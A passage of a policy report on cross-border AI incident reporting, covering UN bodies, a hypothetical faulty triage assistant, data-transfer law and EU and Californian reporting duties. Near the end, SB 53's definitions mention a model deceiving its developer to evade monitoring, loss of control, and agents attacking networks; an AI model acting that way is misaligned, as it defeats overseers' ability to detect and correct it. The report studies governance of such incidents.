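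The Panel treats incident reporting as one way to track how AI systems behave after release, alongside data on how people use them. It cites the incident databases of the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and notes that other high-risk industries keep similar records. It also identifies a gap in what developers can observe, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what it does. A reporting duty on developers would not close this gap, because they may have no logs to hand over after an accident.

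The Panel's members could study a collection of incident reports and publish what they learned, and they plan to issue short briefs on pressing issues between annual reports. They have the expertise to judge whether a company's account is plausible, but they have no inspectors and no power to demand the logs that would show whether it is true. As a scientific body that publishes by broad consensus, the Panel is also poorly suited to issuing urgent warnings. Its mandate excludes military AI, and therefore accidents with AI weapons. The Panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", and a yearly review of serious accidents would be a natural one.

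### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution set up a yearly meeting on AI governance, open to every member state, where governments, companies and researchers exchange practices and look for common approaches. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

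The Global Dialogue's main output is a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of emerging agreement that few governments would object to: AI holds promise as well as risk, countries are unequally equipped for it, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone.

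In the session on safety, the co-chair speaking for Costa Rica makes a more practical proposal, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. It calls for a "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting. This would include shared terms, comparable classes of risk and "interoperable incident reporting", so that a report written in one country would make sense in another. Each country could introduce the changes at a pace it could manage.

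At the same session, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that has to comply with many countries' rules, said this is harder than it sounds because different rules use the same word to mean different things. When Infosys tried to use AI to match the rules to one another, it found that "transparency" in one international standard means being able to explain a model, while in the EU's AI Act it means being able to produce evidence such as system logs. Two countries could likewise agree to report "incidents" transparently and then send each other different information. Ahmed's solution was to compare the detailed requirements behind the shared terms. This is slow, but a body with ten months between meetings has time to do it.

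The Dialogue cannot receive or verify reports, and its two-day annual meeting is too infrequent for passing on alerts. Participants can learn about accidents there after someone has discovered them.

The UN already has something closer to an alert channel for cybersecurity. States in its cybersecurity talks keep a Points of Contact Directory, which lists the officials to reach in each country about a serious cyber incident. They discussed the directory in New York on 23 July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The chair was Egriselda López of El Salvador, who had co-chaired the AI Dialogue two weeks earlier. A similar list for AI accidents would cost little, and it would have given Australia's officials an American counterpart to call. It would have given OpenAI a contact only if governments had opened the list to companies. Although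 the list would not provide any verification, it could keep the next warning from sitting in a shared inbox.

### Affected by failures, left out of the information

The Panel cites an estimate by UNCTAD that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Since 163 delegations went to Geneva, the figure now overstates how many countries are absent from such meetings, but it may still be a fair guide to how many would not hear about an accident. The 2026 G7 summit in France discussed incident sharing, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The hosts invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, but most poorer countries were not there.

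Yet AI failures can hit poorer countries particularly hard. Tigrinya has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Panel reports that machine translation into the language has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", and smallpox into syphilis. It also finds that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text. If such a mistake harmed a patient, the local health ministry might have nobody who could trace the cause and no legal power over a developer abroad. The developer might have no tester who reads Tigrinya. A clinic across the border could keep using the same tool without being warned.

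Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that bodies outside the UN make this worse because each chooses its own members and gives outsiders no standing. For a state with nothing to trade, Schoemaker writes, these bodies are "not governance mechanisms but queues". Schoemaker works for UNU and might be expected to favour the UN, but the point about standing holds, since a country outside an information-sharing group has no right to learn what the members know, even when its own citizens are at risk.

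Sharing hazardous details with every government carries a serious risk. If more than 190 governments received a working attack method, some would leak it and others would use it. Alerts that leave out such details don't carry this risk. For example, a notice that a certain translation tool makes dangerous medical errors in Tigrinya doesn't help attackers, and a nurse can act on it the same day.

An alert is of little use to a ministry with no one to act on it. Schoemaker therefore wants wider access to negotiations and money for expertise to come together, "or neither works". The UN has a training network with centres nominated in more than twenty countries, and its Secretary-General has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. Paying a few people in each country to receive and assess accident reports would take a small part of that fund.

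Governments will review the Compact in 2027 but have not yet decided how broad the review will be. Schoemaker wants them to examine arrangements outside the UN as well, and to try peer review, in which states assess one another's conduct without binding powers. In a broad review, governments could ask every group that shares incident information what it does for countries outside it, which they would have little reason to do if they looked only at the Compact's own paragraphs.

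## How data-transfer laws would affect an investigation

A country that hears of an AI accident, through the UN or otherwise, may still need evidence from abroad to find the cause. Data-transfer laws affect what evidence it can get and how quickly.

Suppose an American company makes a medical triage assistant, which reads a patient's description of their symptoms and advises how urgently they need care. Hospitals in Germany, Japan and China use it and keep their transcripts in their own country. The tool's past performance suggests 4 serious errors per country every three months, such as telling someone who needs an ambulance to stay in bed. In the three months after a software update, the number in each country rises to 8.

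### Why the regulators need one another's numbers

Eight errors instead of four sounds alarming, but rare events sometimes bunch together by chance. The Poisson model estimates how often that happens. It needs only the average number of events and the assumption that each happens independently of the others. If the average is m, the probability of exactly k events is:

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With an average of 4, the chance of no errors is 1.8% and the chance of exactly one is 7.3%. The chances of zero to seven errors add up to about 95%, which leaves about 5% for eight or more. A regulator watching twenty normally working tools would expect one of them to have eight or more errors every quarter. So none of the three regulators has strong grounds to withdraw the assistant based on its own figures.

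Together, the three countries have 24 errors where they expected 12. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.15%. Pooling helps because chance variations in different countries tend to cancel out. A typical chance variation is the square root of the average, which is 2 errors in one country and about 3.5 in all three. The excess is 4 errors in one country, or twice the typical variation, and 12 in all three, or about three and a half times the typical variation.

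The answer depends on an accurate estimate of the expected number of errors. If the true average were 6 errors per country, a combined total of 24 or more would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The regulators would also have to use the same definition of a serious error and check that patients had not used the assistant more, for example during a flu outbreak. Even so, the pooled figures would justify an urgent inquiry.

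The figures are also fairly easy to share. A total of eight errors doesn't identify anyone, and neither the European Union's data protection law nor China's applies to properly anonymised information. A table that broke the errors down by town, age and week might not count as anonymised, because someone could be identifiable as the only 91-year-old in it.

But investigators cannot tell from counts why the assistant fails. Suppose that since the update it has tended to attribute breathlessness to anxiety when a patient mentions taking antidepressants. To discover that, investigators have to read what patients wrote, and they may also need several thousand ordinary consultations for comparison. These transcripts are full of medical details, and the law treats them very differently from the counts.

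### The German transcripts

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the Union. Before sending patient records to investigators in such a country, a hospital in Berlin first needs a lawful reason to use the records for an investigation, and then a lawful way to transfer them. The *Guidelines on Article 49 of Regulation 2016/679* (2018), by the Article 29 Working Party, a former committee of European privacy regulators, call this a "two-step test". German doctors also risk prison if they reveal patients' secrets without authority, whether or not the data leaves the country.

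The easiest way to send the transcripts is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough. The hospital then needs no specific authorisation for the transfer. The Commission has made such a decision for Japan, so the hospital could send the transcripts to a Japanese company that the decision covers. But the original decision was for businesses, so sending them directly to a Japanese ministry might require another legal basis.

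For the United States, the decision covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and publicly promised to follow its rules. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports more than 3,700 participants. If the developer is one of them, the hospital could send it the transcripts the same day.

The framework may not last, though. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the EU's Court of Justice struck down both predecessors because of American surveillance and weak remedies for Europeans. A lower EU court upheld the current framework in September 2025, but Philippe Latombe, a French politician, has asked the Court of Justice to annul it, according to his appeal notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

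A US Supreme Court ruling has since allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. The privacy group noyb responded with an article titled *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. According to Duball, officials on both sides told a conference in November 2026 that the framework remains sound. They have an interest in saying so, but the framework is still in force, so a hospital can rely on it.

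If the developer has not joined, it can sign standard contractual clauses, a template in which the recipient promises to protect the data and gives patients enforceable rights. These need no regulator's approval either. The hospital must still check that the receiving country's law will let the recipient keep its promises. This check is a serious obstacle for transfers to China, which has no adequacy decision. In May 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China view European users' data without showing that it would be adequately protected there.

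The clauses suit companies better than foreign regulators, which rarely agree to let private individuals enforce a contract against them. Article 46 also lets public bodies use a binding agreement, or a less formal administrative arrangement that a data protection authority must authorise. Either takes much longer than an emergency allows. Article 44 extends the protection to later transfers, so the American developer could not simply forward the German transcripts to investigators in Beijing.

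Article 49 lists exceptions for cases where none of these routes is available. Several might fit the eight German transcripts:

- Patients can consent. The hospital must ask about this particular transfer and explain its risks, and patients can change their minds. Public authorities exercising their official powers cannot use this exception.
- The hospital can send data to protect someone's life, including another patient's, but only if the person whose data it is cannot consent. A patient who has recovered and is at home must be asked.
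- It can send data for important reasons of public interest, which EU or German law must recognise. A foreign regulator's view that its inquiry is important is not enough.
- It can send data for "compelling legitimate interests" if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns few people. The hospital has to tell both the patients and the data protection authority. This also excludes public authorities exercising their official powers.

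The EDPB (2020), the board that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepted in its guidelines on Covid-19 research that the public-interest exception could allow public and private bodies to transfer health data urgently to fight the pandemic. It considered this a temporary measure and wanted proper safeguards for repeated transfers. A faulty triage tool is a much smaller emergency, but the same reasoning could cover a first batch of transcripts if German or EU law recognised the inquiry as an important public interest.

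If China's medical regulator ordered the Berlin hospital to hand over its transcripts, Article 48 would give the order no force in the EU unless it was based on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which governments collect evidence for one another. The hospital could still send the transcripts if, for example, an exception in Article 49 applied, because Article 48 applies "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer".

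The EDPB's consultation draft of its guidelines on Article 48 (2024) covers requests that a foreign authority makes directly to a private body in the EU. The EDPB issued the final version in June 2025. The Article 29 Working Party had already advised companies that, where a treaty exists, they should generally refuse such requests and refer the authority to the treaty.

The rules on coded data are changing. Hospitals often pseudonymise data, which means they replace names with codes and keep the key. The EDPB treated such data as personal data in 2020. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The Commission then proposed writing a similar idea into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

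Member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. For now, a hospital would be unwise to assume that pseudonymising the transcripts frees it from the transfer rules.

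Japan's law would pose fewer problems for the eight transcripts from Japan. It generally requires a patient's consent before a company sends data to a recipient abroad, unless the recipient offers equivalent protection. It also has exceptions for protecting life and public health when consent is hard to obtain.

### The Chinese transcripts

China introduced broad data localisation requirements in 2017, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows*, and has since built a detailed system for deciding which data may leave the country. It relaxed the rules in March 2024 with the Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. A hospital's obligations depend mainly on how many people's data it wants to send abroad and how sensitive the data is.

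Health data is sensitive under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. If a hospital sends sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people in a year, it can use a standard contract or get a certificate from an approved body under new rules that came into force on 1 January 2026. The contract would be quicker for eight transcripts. The hospital has to assess the risks first. It can send the data once the contract takes effect, and has to file the contract with the authorities within ten working days.

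If investigators wanted 12,000 ordinary consultations for comparison, the hospital would need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The initial checks can take twelve working days and the assessment another 45, or longer in complicated cases, so the wait could exceed eleven weeks. Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export personal data about any number of people, unless an exemption applies. Anyone exporting "important data", meaning information that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked, also needs one.

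An emergency exemption removes the need for an assessment, contract or certificate when a transfer is truly necessary to protect people's lives, health or property. It does not apply to important data. Unlike the GDPR's exception for protecting life, it does not require the patient to be incapable of consenting. Regulations that took effect in January 2025 restate this exemption and add one for transfers an organisation must make to carry out its legal duties.

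The emergency exemption would probably cover the eight transcripts while the assistant was still giving dangerous advice. Once hospitals had switched it off, they would find it harder to argue that the transfer could not wait for a contract.

Chinese law is much stricter when the recipient is a foreign authority. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (2021) forbids anyone to give personal data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the government's approval. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) applies the same rule to all data. A hospital might therefore need approval even to tell a foreign regulator with enforcement powers that there were eight errors.

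Neither law makes clear whether a foreign medical regulator counts as a law enforcement body, and hospitals have reason to assume that it might. Breaking the Data Security Law's rule can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases. The laws also set no deadline for the government to approve a request, which in an urgent case matters more than the size of any fine. The safest channel for the count is China's own medical regulator, which could publish the figure or pass it on.

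### The American records

The United States has no general law against sending personal data abroad, so the developer can usually give investigators in any of the three countries its test results and a description of the update. The restriction most likely to matter is a Justice Department rule meant to keep Americans' sensitive data away from six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The department issued the rule in December 2024, under Joe Biden, and Donald Trump's administration let it take effect on 8 April 2025. Its requirements for audits and other checks took effect on 6 October.

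The rule protects data about people in the United States, so it does not stop the developer from discussing German, Japanese or Chinese patients with Chinese investigators. It would matter if the investigators asked for, say, the records of 50,000 American patients that the company had used to test the assistant, because health data on more than 10,000 Americans within a year counts as "bulk" data. The rule covers such data even when it is anonymised or encrypted.

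The rule bars companies from selling or licensing bulk data to a country of concern, or to people and companies closely tied to one. It allows some contracts with suppliers and employees there if the company follows federal security requirements. The rule targets commercial dealings, so it may not apply to evidence that a company gives a Chinese regulator free of charge. It also exempts some de-identified data that regulators require to approve a medical device or monitor its safety. A company could ask the Justice Department for an opinion or a licence, and most would probably do so before sending anything, since a deliberate violation can lead to prison.

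The table assumes that the sender already has a lawful reason to use the data for the investigation.

| Evidence | Can move at once | Needs approval or preparation | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| German transcripts | To an American company in the Data Privacy Framework, a Japanese company covered by the adequacy decision, or a company with suitable clauses already in place | To a foreign regulator under an administrative arrangement | To anyone if the only justification is a foreign order with no international agreement behind it |
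| Chinese transcripts | To the developer in a genuine emergency | Eight transcripts: a contract or certificate. More than 10,000 people: normally a security assessment | To a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without government approval |
| American patients' test records | To Germany or Japan, as far as this rule is concerned | To some Chinese suppliers or staff, with security measures | Bulk sales or licensing to China |
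| Anonymous error counts | From Germany, Japan and the United States | From China to a foreign authority with enforcement powers, probably | None of these laws bars them outright |

### Legal bars, caution and excuses

A company that withholds evidence may have no legal choice, or it may be cautious or using the law as an excuse. Outsiders can begin to tell which is true by asking which document the company is withholding and which legal provision prevents it from sharing. China's ban on giving data to foreign enforcement bodies without approval is a real legal barrier, and so is the GDPR when a hospital has no adequacy decision, safeguard or exception to rely on.

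It is harder to judge how much companies' caution would delay an investigation. Breaching the GDPR's transfer rules can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the rules set no penalty for sending useful evidence too late. A careful lawyer will therefore tend to advise delay. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that European regulators disagree about key concepts in the rules, so a company can't always find out in advance what they will accept. The European Data Protection Board published its advice on research only after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. Regulators could reduce delays in a safety emergency by publishing advice before one happens.

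A company that cites privacy to withhold evidence containing no personal data is making an excuse. The developer's list of changes in the update, the release date and the results of tests on invented patients usually contain none. If the company is protecting a genuine trade secret, it should say so, because a regulator can often deal with that through a confidentiality agreement. No privacy law would prevent the company from sending an alert that the assistant's rate of serious errors has doubled. Data law also does not seem to have caused the delay in the Medicare case.

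### Ways to share less than the raw transcripts

Hospital staff could redact the 24 transcripts by hand in a day or so. They would remove names, addresses and dates, and perhaps medicines, since a rare prescription can identify someone. But here the antidepressants are the clue to the cause, and a cautious redactor who does not know this could easily delete them. Redacting 12,000 consultations would require software, which would miss some identifying details, especially when patients write in their own words about their families or jobs.

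Each country's doctors could instead read their own transcripts and share only the totals. If antidepressants appeared in 19 of the 24 failures but in only a tenth of ordinary consultations, the totals would link the fault to antidepressants without revealing any patient's words. But somebody would first have to think of counting antidepressants. One person reading all 24 failures would probably notice the pattern, while doctors who see only eight each may not.

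Statisticians can protect published counts further by adding random noise, a method called differential privacy, but the noise can hide real differences when the counts are small. With a common form of the method, a moderate setting would typically change each country's count by one or two. A setting ten times stricter would typically change it by about 14, which would hide an excess of four.

Once doctors suspect a cause, they can invent a patient who takes antidepressants and is short of breath, and check whether the assistant gives the same bad advice. They can send this case to any country because it describes no real person, so the developer can run it in its own laboratory. The test will only work if the developer has kept the faulty version of the software. The assistant may also answer differently each time, so testers would have to run the case repeatedly.

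Another approach is to send the analysis to the data. The developer writes a program, and each hospital runs it on its own transcripts and shares only the results. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines this way through its Sentinel system, in which insurers and health providers keep their records and return summaries. This approach works well if all participants have stored their data in the same format, which takes years of preparation. The hospitals would need to check the program before running it and the results before releasing them. If the analysis required a copy of the model, the developer would also risk having it stolen.

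Engineers could also travel to the hospitals and read the transcripts there. This avoids sending files abroad, although taking home notes on patients would count as a transfer. Viewing the transcripts remotely from the United States would also count as one, as TikTok's fine shows. On-site work is slow and expensive, and the host controls what visitors see. The investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the Hugging Face break-in had to accept limits on the questions they could study and what they could publish.

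In China, foreign officials would also need the government's permission. For more than a decade, China kept an American audit regulator from fully inspecting the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress threatened, in a 2020 law, to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the records. China can allow such access, but it took great financial pressure, and Germany or Japan would have no comparable leverage in a case involving a triage tool.

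Most of these methods work much better if the parties have prepared. When hospitals buy the assistant, they can sign the transfer clauses, require the developer to keep old versions, and agree on a format for transcripts, all without a treaty.

Regulators need their own agreements, and finance has a precedent. In 2019 Europe's privacy regulators approved an administrative arrangement that lets financial supervisors exchange personal data with counterparts outside the EU. A similar arrangement for AI accidents could name the officials who may receive transcripts, ban their use outside the investigation, and set a date for deleting them. It could work alongside the confidentiality agreements that the EU's AI Act allows.

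*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of four Asian and European countries for the United Nations University, describes making laws work together as a "third way" between fragmentation and identical rules. An agreement limited to accident evidence would be a modest example. It could still take years to negotiate and would not help countries that had not joined. The Chinese government could also keep the right to refuse each request, in which case foreign regulators would know whom to ask for evidence but not whether they would get it.

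### The case for keeping the limits

Patients tell a triage assistant things they may not have told their families, for example that they are suicidal, pregnant or taking illegal drugs. If those transcripts leak, nobody can make them private again. Patients who fear that strangers abroad will read their words may also leave out important symptoms, which would make the assistant less safe.

A patient in Berlin can complain to a German regulator and sue in a German court, but may have no practical remedy once the data is in another country. The EU's highest court has twice struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States, a close ally, over this problem. European privacy objections are therefore hard to dismiss as a pretext.

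The recipient may also use the data for purposes other than the investigation. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a case in which South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay, a Chinese payments company, to destroy AI models containing personal information that had been unlawfully transferred to China. The triage company would obviously be tempted to train its next model on the transcripts from the investigation. If it had received them unlawfully, a regulator might order it to destroy that repaired model.

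Governments have their own reasons to restrict data transfers. Large collections of health records could help a foreign intelligence service find people to blackmail or recruit. American officials fear that China will use Americans' data this way, and China has the same worry about the United States. Governments can also fairly object to a foreign regulator giving orders directly to a hospital that answers to their own courts. Article 48 of the GDPR and China's approval rules both address this objection by directing foreign authorities towards agreements between governments. But independent courts can review how European authorities apply the GDPR, while the Chinese government has wide discretion to refuse requests and could use it to avoid embarrassment.

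These are good reasons to keep most of the limits on transcripts, and the limits reduce safety less than it first appears. The three regulators could suspend the assistant based on the pooled counts, before anyone knew why it was failing. Patients would lose a useful service until it was repaired, which could harm them where doctors are scarce, but they would no longer receive its dangerous advice.

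Sharing technical evidence quickly matters more when nobody can stop an AI system without it, as might happen with an agent moving through other people's networks. The owners of those networks would need to know within hours which accounts and security weaknesses the agent was using. Most of this evidence would not be medical, but logs often include names and internet addresses that count as personal data. The emergency exceptions in data-transfer laws should cover what responders need to contain the damage, and privacy regulators could confirm this now.

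## Legal duties to report: the European Union and California

Data-transfer laws limit what evidence may leave a country, while reporting laws in the European Union and California require companies to disclose that an accident has happened. Several leading developers are based in California and also sell in Europe, so they may have to comply with both sets of reporting laws.

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for sorting job applications, assessing borrowers and running water supplies. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. The Act applies to any provider that puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as shown in the marked-up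 text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
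- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's, but the threshold is higher. It excludes near misses and appears to exclude intrusions that leave no provable damage, such as the Medicare breach.

In another respect the definition is wide, because the word "indirectly" means it can cover a tumour that a doctor missed after software marked the scan as clear, even though the doctor made the final decision. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that industry has broadly criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. That criticism is fair for "serious harm to property", for which the Act gives no figure, but the vagueness matters much less when someone has died.

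### Reporting under Article 73

Suppose a company's software controls the pumps in a city's water network, and a malfunction does lasting damage that cuts off the supply. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the company to report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in each member state where it occurred. The company must report immediately after establishing that its software caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it.

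Working out the cause could take months, so there is also an outer limit. It normally runs from the day the company becomes aware of the serious incident, though in some cases it can run from the day its customer does:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states;
- 10 days for a death, with the report due as soon as the company suspects a link;
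- 15 days for any other serious incident.

The water company therefore has two days at most. If its engineers identify a likely fault after six hours, it has to report then.

Two days is rarely long enough to find a root cause, so the company may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause, because installing a repaired version might destroy the best evidence. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include removing the product from the market.

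The outer limit for reporting may not bind a company that doubts its AI system was responsible for a harm. A "serious incident" is by definition one that an AI system led to, so the company can argue that it is not yet aware of one. The European Commission's guidance could close this gap by starting the reporting period when a company learns of the harm and has any reason to suspect its own system.

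Article 73 would cover very little of what could go wrong with the triage assistant in the previous section. If the assistant is a medical device, the AI Act requires the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the company reports deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device rules. Unlike Article 73, those rules also generally require a manufacturer to report a safety correction it makes to a device outside the EU if it sells the same device in the EU.

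### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also report to national authorities "as appropriate". The article's only time limit is "without undue delay".

The actual numbers come from a voluntary code of practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

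- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and what it recommends the authorities do. The company notes anything it does not yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

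The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal, it lacks a clear field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last. This is a small fault, but it could confuse an official who receives several versions of a report.

A developer that has not signed the code must still report, but has no agreed number of days in which to do so. Meta, for example, refused to sign when the code appeared in July 2025. Even for companies that sign, the code has "limited legal effect", according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act.

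The five-day limit comes closest to covering agents that break into other organisations' computers, but a cyberattack is not one of the four results in Article 3(49). A developer could therefore argue that it has to report an attack only if the attack also caused death, serious damage or another listed harm. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release, while act legal says the code covers a model's whole life. If the five-day limit applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the AI Office by 17 August, more than three weeks before it told Services Australia.

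### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The law was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

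The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice it binds almost nobody yet, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates from the Act, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. This exemption covers every high-risk system now on sale. Formal trials in real-world conditions may be an exception, because the article on those trials has its own requirement to report serious incidents.

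Under Article 111(2), a company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without any duty under Article 73, as long as it did not change the design. Cuatrecasas explains that further units of the same model are also exempt. The exemption has an end date, 2 August 2030, only for systems intended for public authorities. Sparing companies from redesigning old products is a reasonable aim, but reporting a death would not require a redesign.

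The guidance on Article 73, which the Act required by 2 August 2025, is also late. The European Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The delay does less harm now that companies have until at least December 2027.

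The Omnibus did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 55. That duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU therefore has an enforceable reporting duty for the largest models but almost none for the high-risk systems that legislators wrote Article 73 to cover.

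### Where a European report goes

A national authority that receives an Article 73 report must immediately notify the Commission, whether or not it takes action. It does this under the EU's general rules on unsafe products, whose rapid alert system also reaches the other member states. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality regulators.

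Under the Omnibus, companies supervised by the AI Office send their reports on high-risk systems there instead of to national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and of AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products, police and border agencies, banks and courts.

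The AI Office must then "promptly transmit" the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be the country that needs the warning. Suppose the company's representative is in Ireland and its system has injured people in Portugal. The new Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform Ireland, but not Portugal. The AI Office could still inform Portugal, and would have to before taking the system off the Portuguese market. But under the original Article 73, Portugal would have received the report directly. This looks like an oversight, and legislators could correct it by adding the member states where the harm occurred to those the AI Office must inform.

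The AI Office can order the companies it supervises in this way to hand over documents, preserve data and give it access to their systems. It can inspect their premises only inside the Union, so it cannot send inspectors to copy logs at an office in San Francisco. However, it can fine a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day until it complies.

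Article 78 governs what officials may pass on. They must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations, and may request only the data they strictly need. Article 55 applies the same protection to reports about models. But under Article 78(4), these confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. A regulator therefore could not fairly cite confidentiality as a reason not to warn another member state.

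Sending confidential information outside the EU is harder. Article 78(5) permits it only where necessary, and only to regulators in countries that have a confidentiality agreement with the Commission or a member state. A foreign regulator has no right to receive anything. Any transfer of personal data must also comply with the GDPR's transfer rules. The AI Office may use what it learns through its new investigative powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation", so it might hesitate to give such evidence to Australian prosecutors. A bare alert normally contains nothing confidential, so the AI Office could send one to Canberra without any agreement.

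### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
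- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

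The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES is much shorter than the EU's. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later.

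Cal OES or the state's attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the text of the reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal database. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the report under California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES has to produce an annual summary with the names removed.

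| | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure failure | 2 days | 2 days | 15 days, if it is also a critical safety incident |
| Cyberattack by a model | No separate limit | 5 days, if serious | 15 days, if it is also a critical safety incident |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, if it is also a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
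| First recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office | Cal OES |
| In practice, applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 for new models | January 2026 |

### The law's first test

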